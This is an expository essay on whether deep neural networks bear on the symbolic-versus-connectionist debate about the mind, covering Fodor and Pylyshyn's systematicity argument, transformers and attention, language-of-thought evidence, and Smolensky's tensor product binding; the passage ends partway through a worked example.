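# Does progress in deep neural networks bear on the old debates about how the mind works?

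## Symbols, networks and what has changed since the 1980s

Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers, has two main theories of what thinking is. According to the classical, or symbolic, theory, thinking consists of applying rules to structured symbols, much as a computer program manipulates the expressions of a formal language. The rival theory, connectionism, explains cognition by networks of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, whose connection strengths change with experience. Supporters of the two theories have argued openly since the 1980s, and for most of that time the networks were small and their achievements modest. Since about 2012, however, deep neural networks, which have many layers of units and learn by gradually correcting their errors, have mastered many of the tasks that critics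 had thought beyond them. Philosophers and cognitive scientists now disagree about what this success shows, if anything, about human minds.

### Thinking as the manipulation of symbols

In the 1960s and 1970s, almost every computational model of the mind was symbolic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, stated the general idea behind those models in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression stands for an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object.

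One rule of logic shows how such a system works. Suppose the machine stores the expression "whales are mammals AND Paris is north of London". One of its processes takes any expression of the form "X AND Y", finds the AND, and copies only X, the part to its left. Here it produces "whales are mammals". The same steps turn "snow is white AND grass is green" into "snow is white". X is a variable, a slot that any sentence can fill, and variable binding is the linking of a particular sentence to that slot. The process responds only to the shape and position of the marks, yet it never derives a false expression from a true one.

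Newell and Simon hypothesised that symbol systems are both "necessary and sufficient" for general intelligence. By "sufficient" they meant that a large enough symbol system, organised in the right way, can behave intelligently. By "necessary", the bolder claim, they meant that anything that shows general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They offered the hypothesis as an empirical law, comparable to the biological doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and granted that it could be false. Because the claim is about what analysis would show, an intelligent neural network refutes it only if analysis fails to find a symbol system inside the network.

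The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a corresponding claim about human thought in *The Language of Thought* (1975), which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts as the first book-length treatment of the subject. He proposed that thoughts, like sentences, have reusable parts that combine in a grammar-like structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a mental word for whales and a mental word for mammals, which combine into the mental sentence "whales are mammals". Someone who believes that sentence and also believes that Moby Dick is a whale can mechanically infer that Moby Dick is a mammal. The rule for this inference may be built into how her mind works rather than written down in it.

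Fodor argued mainly from the psychology of his day. Its best theories of perception, decision-making and language comprehension all described computations over mental representations, and he took that as good reason to think such representations exist. The hypothesis also offered a way to explain how a physical thing can be rational. If mental operations depend on the form of mental sentences, and inferences of the right form lead from truths to further truths, then a brain that obeys only physical law can still follow an argument.

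### Units, weights and layers

A neural network consists of units, each with a numerical level of activity, and weighted links between them. It has no store of sentences and no central processor that applies rules to them. A unit multiplies the activity arriving over each link by that link's weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into its own activity with a simple function. In the simplest case, the unit is on (1) when the sum exceeds a threshold and off (0) when it does not. The units usually form layers: an input layer that takes in the data, an output layer whose activity is the network's answer, and often one or more hidden layers in between.

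Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced units of this kind in 1943 and proved that networks of them can compute any logical function, so networks and logic were not opposed at first. In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt showed that his perceptron, a network with trainable weights, could learn to classify patterns, as Millière recounts in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024).

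The simple perceptron had a single layer of adjustable weights, so it could not compute some simple functions. One is "exclusive or", which requires a unit with two inputs to come on when exactly one of them is on. Suppose the inputs have weights *v* and *w*, and the unit comes on when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* cannot be less than 0. Either input alone must switch the unit on, so *v* and *w* must each exceed *t*. But then *v* + *w* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*, so the unit also comes on when both inputs are on. Adding a hidden layer solves the problem. Let one hidden unit come on when at least one input is on, and another only when both are. If the output unit has a weight of +1 from the first hidden unit, a weight of −1 from the second, and a threshold of 0.5, it comes on only when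 exactly one input is on.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out limits of this sort in *Perceptrons* (1969), and interest in networks declined for more than a decade. Hidden layers were the obvious remedy, but they raised a new problem, because the training data give the right answers only for the output units and do not specify what a hidden unit should do.

Backpropagation, the method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, gets round this. The network receives an input for which the trainer has the correct output. A program compares the network's output with the correct one and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. It then works backwards from the output layer and calculates, for every weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that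 lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more examples. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out that this procedure presupposes little. It is the same whether a person supplied the correct answers or a program drew them from the data, and nobody has to write out the candidate hypotheses beforehand, as builders of other statistical models of learning usually must.

After training, a hidden unit rarely stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, a word or an object corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns. A toy version with three units might represent dogs as (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), cats as (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) and lorries as (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). Because cats and dogs have nearly the same pattern, much of what the network learns about dogs carries over to cats, which is a real advantage in learning from examples. Distributed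 representations also drew criticism. In "X AND Y" the parts sit side by side and a process can pick one out, but it is far from obvious what would count as a part of a blended pattern, or how a network could access it.

### The revival of 1986 and the quarrel over the past tense

Hidden layers, backpropagation and distributed representations revived connectionism in the mid-1980s. Its leading proponents called their approach parallel distributed processing and hoped it would provide "computationally sufficient and psychologically accurate mechanistic accounts" of human cognition (quoted in Rothschild). Much of the argument that followed was about one small model.

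English past tenses seem to require a rule that adds "-ed" and a memorised list of exceptions such as "went" and "sang". Children often begin with "went", later say "goed", and eventually return to "went". The natural explanation was that they start saying "goed" when they discover the rule. Rumelhart and James McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), trained a network to convert the sound pattern of a verb's stem into that of its past tense. The network used a single set of weights for every verb and contained no rule or list. They trained it first on ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then on about four hundred more, mostly regular. It got the irregular verbs right at first, then began adding "-ed" to them, and later recovered. It also produced acceptable past tenses for many verbs outside its training set.

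Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the childlike dip was a product of the training schedule, which suddenly added many regular verbs, and that the speech children hear does not change so abruptly. Because the network received only sounds, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. It also made some errors unlike any that children make, such as producing something like "membled" for the past tense of "mail", which a rule that adds "-ed" to any stem would not do.

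Much of the later debate follows the same pattern. Rumelhart and McClelland had shown that rule-like behaviour can arise in a system with no explicit rule. Their critics replied that the behaviour was only roughly right, and that fully correct behaviour requires operations on variables. In the same volume of the journal *Cognition*, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn extended this objection from verbs to thought in general.

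Scepticism of this kind was still widespread at the turn of the century. The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote in 2002 that the successes of such networks had been limited, "mostly being confined to various forms of pattern recognition", and that there were "principled reasons for thinking that such models cannot explain" structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild, who quotes him, judges the claim no longer plausible.

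### Depth, scale and attention

The networks that changed the debate still consist of weighted links and learn by backpropagation, as those of the 1980s did. They are deeper and much larger, and those that process language have a different architecture.

Buckner (2018), in *Deep Learning*, contrasts the typical network of 1980 to 1995, which had at most three or four layers between input and output, with image-recognition networks that have from five layers to 250 or more. Adding the first hidden layer let networks compute new kinds of functions, such as "exclusive or". Further layers mainly improve efficiency, because each one can reuse the results of the layer below. In a network for photographs, the early layers detect edges, the next combine edges into angles, and later ones combine angles into the outlines of objects, so the same edge detector serves for every object with that kind of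 edge. When a problem has this layered structure, the savings grow exponentially with depth. Buckner argues that such "mere efficiency gains" matter because they could determine whether an animal with limited time and resources outcompetes its rivals. In 2012 a deep network beat every other program by a wide margin at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and deep learning soon spread to speech, translation and games.

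Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern networks can have trillions of weights, and that developers routinely train large language models on trillions of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. A large language model is a deep network whose main training task is to predict the next token of a text. Because the text supplies the correct answers, no one has to label the data, which makes training on this scale possible. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems in written steps. Rothschild finds it startling that such an unremarkable method produces systems that translate, summarise and hold a conversation.

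Predicting the next word often depends on a word much earlier in the text. After "The dogs that the man left in the garden", the next word should be "were" rather than "was" because the subject is "dogs", even though two singular nouns are closer. Before the transformer architecture was introduced in 2017, language networks read one word at a time and carried everything forward in a running summary, in which early details tended to fade. The transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every position in the text and moves information directly between positions through a mechanism called attention.

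The network uses learned weights to compute three more lists from the list at each position, called the query, the key and the value. To update the position of "garden", it compares the query there with the key at every position up to and including that one. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, so a query and a key with similar patterns score high. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and mixes the values in those proportions. Suppose training has shaped the weights so that the query at a point where a verb is due resembles the keys of subject nouns. "Dogs" might then receive a share of 0.9, and the position of "garden" would receive mostly the value from "dogs", which can carry the information that the subject is plural. A transformer makes many such comparisons in parallel and repeats the process in each layer.

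Because the match depends on what the two positions hold, the same weights can find a subject two words back or two hundred. The network also computes the shares afresh for each text, whereas in a standard network of the 1980s the strength of every connection stayed fixed after training. Griffiths and colleagues liken this to how a symbolic program retrieves an item from memory by its address, and they credit it with the transformer's ability to recombine knowledge as needed, which had been the main strength of symbolic systems. However, a symbolic program that binds X to a sentence retrieves exactly that sentence, while attention returns a weighted blend.

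By December 2026 the best of these systems do work that is hard to describe as mere pattern recognition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time human testers took. In METR's original results that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that those that bear on AI research are getting harder to measure. Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.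 In mathematics, a research system at Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a conjecture of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) comes with a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step by fixed rules. Aaronson described what the theorem rules out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), and less than three weeks later he discussed an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

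### Three levels and four answers

Networks can evidently produce the results of structured thinking, since they can produce mathematical proofs, which are as clear a case of it as any. But Carruthers claimed that networks cannot explain such thinking in humans and other animals, and a system may match what people do without working the way people do.

The vision scientist David Marr held that an information-processing system has to make sense at three levels, and one of his examples was a cash register. The computational level concerns what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. The order in which goods reach the till should not change the total, and an item bought and then returned should cost nothing. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and the steps by which it combines them. For example, it might use decimal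 digits and add them from the right, with carrying. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, whether cogs or transistors. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register on different hardware, while another register that works in binary reaches the same totals by other steps.

Classicists and connectionists disagree mainly about how the human mind works at the algorithmic level. Deep networks run on digital computers, which are clear examples of symbol systems, but this does not support the classicist, because the computer's symbols encode weights and activities and so belong to the network's implementation. The dispute is about whether the network's own handling of words and ideas follows symbolic rules. Correct answers do not settle the dispute either. Griffiths and colleagues observe that someone who reasons in accordance with logic may be applying rules of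 inference to symbols, or may be approximating the results of those rules by a process much more like a neural network.

Four answers recur in the current literature on what the progress of neural networks shows about the mind. Classicists hold that a network either lacks the structure of human thought or, where it succeeds, merely implements a symbolic system, carrying out exactly the operations a symbolic theory describes. Connectionists hold that trained networks have a non-classical structure, and that their success makes them serious candidates for an account of how people think. Sceptics hold that a machine's success at a task is not, by itself, evidence of how people perform it. Others seek to reconcile the classical and connectionist theories by assigning them to different levels, with symbolic systems describing the problems the mind has to solve and networks describing the processes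 by which it approximately solves them.

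## The classicist view: networks either miss the structure of thought or merely implement symbols

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), published two years after the past-tense network appeared, Fodor and Pylyshyn made the argument that classicists still rely on. They observed that human mental capacities come in clusters, so that people who have one capacity in a cluster have the others too. We would expect this if thoughts are structured symbols, but if the mind is a network whose states lack such structure, a person could just as easily have one capacity without the rest. They concluded that a network theory is either wrong about thinking or describes only the machinery on which symbolic thinking runs.

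### The argument of 1988

Both sides agree that the mind has states that represent things, but they disagree about whether those states have parts that also represent things. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a classical machine and a network that both infer A from "A and B". The classical machine applies a rule for "X AND Y" to expressions on a tape. The expression "A and B" literally contains "A", and the machine's next step depends on that. The network has a node labelled "A and B", a node labelled "A", and a link through which the first excites the second. Relabelling the nodes with unrelated words would not change how the network runs, because no part of the first node means A.

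Spreading a representation over many units does not solve the problem. The parts of a pattern of activity are constituents only if they have their own meanings and the meaning of the whole is built from them. Representing a thought as a list of features does not solve it either. Suppose the thought that John loves the girl consists of the features "John-as-lover", "loves" and "girl-as-beloved", none of which has any internal parts. "John-as-lover" then has no more in common with "John-as-beloved" than with "has a handle", so nothing connects this thought with the thought that the girl loves John.

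A classical mind must represent explicitly the expressions it operates on, but its rules may be built in. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network therefore does not refute classicism, even if everything they said about verbs is correct.

The traditional example among several that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe is productivity, the capacity to form and understand an unbounded number of new sentences. Nobody lives long enough to use more than a finite number, so this is a claim about competence, the underlying capacity, rather than performance, what people manage within limits of memory and attention. People understand more complicated sentences when they have extra time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they know more than they can ordinarily use. A classical machine has the same division, because a longer tape adds memory without changing the program. But adding units to a network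 changes its connections, which are its program.

Rumelhart and McClelland denied that people have such unbounded capacity, and pointed out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also puts clauses inside clauses, and everyone understands it. Their contrast between tape and units is less sharp now, since a language model that works through a problem in written steps gains memory by writing more text, without changing its weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not want their argument to depend on unbounded capacity, an idealisation their opponents rejected, so they relied mainly on systematicity.

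A native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that animals' thoughts are connected in the same way, so that an animal able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. They held that no mind is "punctate", meaning that its thoughts lack such connections, as they would in a mind able to think exactly seventy-four unrelated thoughts.

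Inference shows the same pattern. People who conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" also conclude it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". On the classical theory, both inferences use the same operation, which detaches a part from an "and" expression. A network with a separate node for each premise could draw the inference from lists of two and four people but not three. Inference also requires words to keep their meanings from one thought to the next. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to proposals that a word has only similar meanings in different contexts, because nobody had described a kind of similarity that would make the inference valid.

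Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a theory of the mind has to identify the mechanism by which nature produces only systematic minds. It was therefore not enough for a connectionist to choose to build only networks that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl". The only such mechanism they knew of was classical architecture. A network that carried out classical operations would be systematic, and they had "no objection at all to networks as potential implementation models". The VAX, a common computer of the time, also processed symbols using a mass of connected switches. On this reading, connectionism describes how the mind's symbol processing is implemented, but psychology still needs its own theories, just as geology needs to describe rocks and rivers as well as molecules.

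Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, note that the description of the argument as a dilemma comes mostly from later writers. They think the label is useful because it separates a prediction from a philosophical claim. Experiments can test the prediction that networks will fail at tasks that require recombining familiar parts. The claim that a successful network would merely implement a symbolic system is harder to test, because it depends on what counts as implementation.

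### Behaving systematically and explaining why

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a very small language to show what kind of explanation the argument requires. It has four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If *a* is Ann, *b* is Bill and *R* is "sees", then aRb means that Ann sees Bill. A lookup table that pairs each sentence with its meaning interprets all four correctly, so its behaviour is perfectly systematic.

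Suppose that every speaker of the language has all four sentences. A table can hold any selection of them, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables, and only one is complete. Suppose instead that a speaker knows the word *R*, some names, and the rule that a name followed by *R* and a name is a sentence. Then there are only four possibilities: with no names she has no sentences, with only *a* she has aRa, with only *b* she has bRb, and with both she has all four. She cannot have aRb without bRa. The symbolic theory thus explains why the sentences occur together, whereas on the table theory this is a coincidence repeated in every speaker.

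Goodale and Mascarenhas direct this point at Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who announced in 2023 that a network trained on many small artificial languages had met the 1988 challenge. They find errors in the network's behaviour, and also argue that even a perfect match with human behaviour would not have met the challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint was that the theory of networks does not explain why minds must behave systematically, and they never denied that a network could behave that way.

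Behaviour can still be good evidence of the mechanism that produces it. Russin and colleagues describe a test proposed by the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another has learned each sentence separately, and they would be indistinguishable on those hundred sentences. Evans suggested teaching both speakers a new name in a single sentence and checking whether they understood it in others. In the smaller language, someone who learns aRc by adding a line to a table now has five sentences, while someone who learns it by adding *c* to her list of names has nine. Such a test can rule out that a speaker relies on a table, but it does not explain why people always learn in the second way.

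The example also shows how Goodale and Mascarenhas differ from Fodor and Pylyshyn, whom they defend. Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that a mind might store the four sentences as a list, probably the most efficient arrangement for so small a language, while a higher-level symbolic description explains why the list is complete. Fodor and Pylyshyn took the classical theory "quite literally", requiring that symbols and their arrangement correspond to physical structures in the brain and that those structures cause behaviour. By that standard, a mind that runs on a list is not classical, even if a grammar describes it well.

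According to Russin and colleagues, David Chalmers objected in 1993 that the argument relies on features that all networks share, including networks that implement classical systems. If those features ruled out systematicity, these implementations would be unsystematic too, which everyone agrees is false. The objection is serious against the claim that networks cannot be systematic. It is weaker against the more careful claim that being a network is not what makes a mind systematic, because a classicist can say that an implementation gets its systematicity from the symbolic system it implements.

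### Whether symbols guarantee systematicity

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa applied the same standard of explanation to classicism and concluded that it fails too. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) restate his main example in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, has a program that lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane" but none of their reversals. The machine is fully classical, because its sentences are made of reusable words and their meanings depend on the words and their order. Yet it can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

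Aizawa compares the situation with a case from astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy's system, where everything circles the Earth, allows them to, so Ptolemy had to add the assumption that the main circles of the two planets keep in line with the Sun. In Copernicus's system, the observation follows from the arrangement itself, because both planets orbit the Sun. A connectionist who stipulates that networks come with matching nodes is in Ptolemy's position, but so is a classicist who stipulates that mental grammars have no odd restrictions. If the grammar builds sentences out of sentences, someone who can think a thought can also think its negation, and the negation of that, but the classicist still has no guarantee that someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

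Robert Hadley also noticed that the two theories are in the same position, but concluded that both explain systematicity once they have suitable extra assumptions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, answered that the assumptions are arbitrary and that neither theory explains it. Eponon and colleagues extend his criticism to current AI, and liken training on human feedback and prompting for written reasoning steps to Ptolemy's additions. The comparison is strained because Ptolemy's assumption changed only a theory about the planets, whereas further training changes the network itself, which may then be systematic for reasons that we could not identify from its architecture alone.

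Classicists usually reply that their theory makes minds systematic by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with sentences such as "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Under the simplest rule, any three names, in any order, make a sentence with "introduced". To let Ann introduce people but never be introduced, the grammar must divide the names into two classes and specify which class may fill which place. A classical system can have such gaps, but each one requires an extra condition that the theorist must justify.

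This reply appeals to simplicity instead of offering a guarantee, and the simplest system depends on the size of the language. With two names and one relation, a table of all four sentences is about as short as a grammar. With ten names, the table has a hundred entries, while the grammar needs only the names, the relation and a rule. Structure is therefore the simpler option for any language of realistic size. But a connectionist can appeal to simplicity too. If training tends to lead networks towards compact solutions, we should also expect systematic networks by default. Whether training does this is an empirical question.

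According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Steven Phillips and William Wilson used category theory, which characterises mathematical objects by the mappings between them, to pick out the symbolic theories that must be systematic, rather than systematic only by default. Their central idea is the universal construction, and the simplest example is a product. For example, a set of possible lovers and a set of possible beloveds might each contain John and Mary. Their product is a set of pairs such that, for every way of assigning a lover and a beloved to each situation, exactly one way of assigning a pair to each situation agrees with it. A set without the pair (Mary, John) fails this condition because a situation in which Mary loves John would have no matching pair. A set that contains that pair twice also fails, because the situation could be assigned either copy. Only the set of all four pairs,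 each included once, meets the condition. If minds represent relations by products, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, without any extra assumption. Aizawa's question then becomes why minds should use products.

### How systematic people are

All of this assumes that human capacities are systematic. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, complains that philosophers treat systematicity as obvious and seldom define it. On the definition he draws from the literature, a language is systematic if any two expressions of the same grammatical kind can combine with the same other expressions to form sentences. English fails this test in every category he tries. "John stowed his gear" is a sentence and "John put his gear" is not, although both verbs take an object. We can say "show Martha the book" but not "describe Martha the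 book", and "almost every apple" but not "almost each apple". Even the favourite example of John and Mary depends on using names, since swapping the pronouns in "he loves her" gives the ungrammatical "her loves he".

One could put "show" and "describe" into different kinds, but if words belong to the same kind only when they can replace each other everywhere, the claim that language is systematic is true by definition and needs no explanation. Johnson thinks the claim that thought is systematic faces problems at least as serious.

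Johnson's examples have more force against a sweeping version of the premise than against the version Fodor and Pylyshyn needed. They conceded that it was "uncertain" how systematic natural languages are. The failures Johnson lists are also failures of grammar. Anyone who hears that Alice "described Martha the book" knows what the speaker meant, so the thought is available even though English has no such sentence for it. His examples do show that human linguistic capacities form clusters with many learned exceptions, which a grammar has to list word by word and which a network learns along with everything else. Millière notes that connectionists cite Johnson to argue that networks need be no more systematic than people.

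### Six marks of a language of thought

Partly because of such disputes, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town* (2022), make little use of systematicity and productivity. Other kinds of representation also have parts that can be recombined, such as the markers on a map. They propose six features that together distinguish a language of thought, and they look for them mainly where one would least expect anything like language, such as in vision, infancy and snap judgement. A system may lack some of the six, but they predict that the features tend to occur together, so finding two or three makes the others more likely.

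Several of the features turn up in research on object files, the temporary records the visual system uses to track things as they move. One feature is that representations have *discrete constituents*. One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and keep "pink", whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch of colour shows both the colour and the shape. People can likewise remember some properties of an object without others. They may forget an object's colour but remember its orientation, or recall whether a book was open but not its colour. The colour and orientation results hold even when experimenters prevent people from putting what they see into words.

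Another feature is *role-filler independence*: an item stays the same whatever position it occupies, and the position stays the same whatever occupies it. "John" is the same word in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of lover is the same too. Visual errors suggest that the mind also represents an object's features separately enough for them to move intact from one object's record to another's. People often remember a feature correctly but assign it to the wrong object, and when two moving objects pass close to each other, a numeral that appeared on one may end up in the record of the other.

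A thought has *predicate-argument structure* when it picks out a thing and attributes something to it, as "Mary is tall" does. The evidence that object files have this structure is that people keep tracking an object when its colour changes or they forget its colour, but lose track of it if it vanishes behind a screen and reappears in an implausible place. Location helps determine which object the file represents, while colour seems to be only a property attributed to that object.

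Quilty-Dunn and colleagues draw their evidence for *logical operators*, mental counterparts of "not", "and", "or" and "if", from research on how people learn new concepts. Steven Piantadosi and his co-workers taught people invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green, and compared their guesses with those of several computer models. Models without logical operators, which relied on features or on similarity to past examples, matched people's guesses worst. Models that built every operator out of a single one did better, those with the full set did better still, and adding "all" and "some" improved the match again. Logical power beyond that made no difference.

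*Abstract content* means that a symbol can stand for bottles in general, without specifying their shape or colour. The evidence here comes from geometry. Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues asked French adults, French kindergartners, and Himba adults from Namibia who had no schooling and no words for geometric shapes to find the odd shape out in a group. All three sets of participants performed more like a model that describes each shape as a list of properties than like the neural networks in the comparison. In related work, people took longer to memorise and recognise shapes that needed a longer description in a small symbolic language.

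The remaining feature is *inferential promiscuity*, which means that a representation is readily used in inferences, automatically and without the help of spoken language. Someone who thinks the keys are in the bag or the coat, and doesn't find them in the bag, looks in the coat. Infants who cannot yet speak keep count of the objects behind a screen and look longer when the wrong number appears. But Susan Carey, who ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind with Fei Xu, finds no good evidence that animals or infants can reason from "A or B" and "not A" to B (Carey 2023). If she is right, the six features do not cluster in the absence of language, contrary to what Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, goes further and argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators are a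 better description of how people ought to think than of how they do think.

The comparisons with networks are also dated. The geometry study used image-processing networks from around 2021, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that transformers or other training methods might match the symbolic models. In their discussion of computer models, they claim only that symbolic models remain fruitful and sometimes fit people best. Millière attributes to them, and to Gary Marcus among others, the bolder claim that networks that equal people across a wide range of tasks must have acquired the core features of a language of thought. This claim restates the 1988 dilemma but emphasizes its second half, that networks which capture the structure of thought merely implement symbols.

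Millière answers that the claim risks making the hypothesis trivial. If any system with reusable, combinable parts has a language of thought, then classicists are right whatever researchers find inside networks, but they are no longer claiming anything definite about the mind. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do make one definite claim, which is that Paul Smolensky's method of combining roles and fillers in vectors lacks full role-filler independence, because the original elements do not keep their identity in the combination. That makes the hypothesis more informative, and it also means that a successful network might have structured thoughts without a language of thought.

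### The case for hybrid systems

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of neural networks, rejects both purely symbolic and purely network-based accounts of the mind. According to Eponon and colleagues, he thinks reliable AI requires both compositional structure and learned representations, and that methods relying on data alone face fundamental limits.

In one of Marcus's examples from the 1990s, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers, but every number in its training is even, so the last digit is always 0. People who see 0010 copied as 0010 and 0110 as 0110 will copy 0111 as 0111, but the network tends to produce 0110. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity that arrives over it, and no activity ever arrived from the last input digit, so the weights on its links never changed. The output unit for that digit also learned to stay off. A program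 with the instruction "output *x*" copies 0111 correctly because *x* stands for any number. Marcus concluded that minds need operations on variables in addition to whatever they learn by association. Joshua Hartshorne and his co-authors take a similar middle position in their commentary on *The Best Game in Town*. They hold that language-like representations are part of the explanation of thought but "cannot be understood independent of the other players".

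Many current AI systems are hybrids of neural networks and symbolic tools. A language model can write a computer program, pass it to an interpreter to run, and read the result. The AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture came with a version for the proof checker Lean. Interpreters and proof checkers are symbol systems of the kind Newell and Simon described, and developers use them where a single error would invalidate the result. This supports Marcus's engineering claim that a learned network and an exact symbolic tool are more dependable together than the network is alone.

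The success of networks that use an outside interpreter or proof checker lends much less support to a hybrid theory of the mind. The network itself writes the program that the interpreter runs and finds the proof that Lean checks. To write a correct program, it must use variables consistently, nest one operation inside another and keep track of what each part is for, which classicists expected only a symbol system to do. The use of an outside interpreter doesn't show whether the network does this with symbols of its own, because that depends on the network's internal workings.

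People use such tools too. Fodor and Pylyshyn took the benefits of pencil and paper as evidence that people's competence exceeds their unaided performance, and one might say the same of a model with an interpreter. But paper only adds memory, while an interpreter carries out the operations itself, so a model's success with one may reflect the interpreter's ability to execute programs as well as the model's ability to write them. Similarly, an accountant with a spreadsheet forms a hybrid system, but the spreadsheet's formulas are not evidence that she thinks in symbols without it.

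## The connectionist view: networks give thought a structure of their own

According to Millière, connectionists resist the 1988 dilemma in two ways. Some follow Johnson in questioning how systematic people are. Others describe networks that do not run a symbolic program but whose states have meaningful parts, as systematic thought seems to require. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky took the second approach in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He showed how to build a pattern of activity for a whole sentence from the patterns for its words, and proved that under certain conditions a network can recover every word exactly.

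### Binding words to roles

The easiest way to combine two patterns is to add them, but addition ignores order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example "cats chase dogs". If the pattern for cats is [1, 2] and the pattern for dogs is [3, 1], then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to [4, 3], ignoring the verb, which contributes the same to each sentence. A network could have one unit for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had already dismissed this proposal, with the example "John-as-lover", because nothing connects the two units.

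Smolensky gives each role a pattern of its own. Let subject be [1, 0] and object be [0, 1]. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern and arrange the products in a grid. This grid is the tensor product of the two patterns, written with the sign ⊗. For cats as subject, the top row is 1 × 1 and 1 × 0, and the bottom row is 2 × 1 and 2 × 0. The network has one unit for each cell. To represent a whole structure *s*, it adds up the grids for all its bindings, cell by cell:

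*s* = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + … = Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the pattern for a filler and *r*ᵢ the pattern for the role it occupies. The two sentences now come out differently (a stroke separates the rows of each grid):

| Sentence | Words simply added | Subject binding | Object binding | Sum of bindings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | [4, 3] | [1, 0 / 2, 0] | [0, 3 / 0, 1] | [1, 3 / 2, 1] |
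| dogs chase cats | [4, 3] | [3, 0 / 1, 0] | [0, 1 / 0, 2] | [3, 1 / 1, 2] |

We find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row of its grid by the subject pattern, number by number, and adding the results. The top row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, making [1, 2], the pattern for cats. The same steps with the object pattern give [3, 1], the pattern for dogs.

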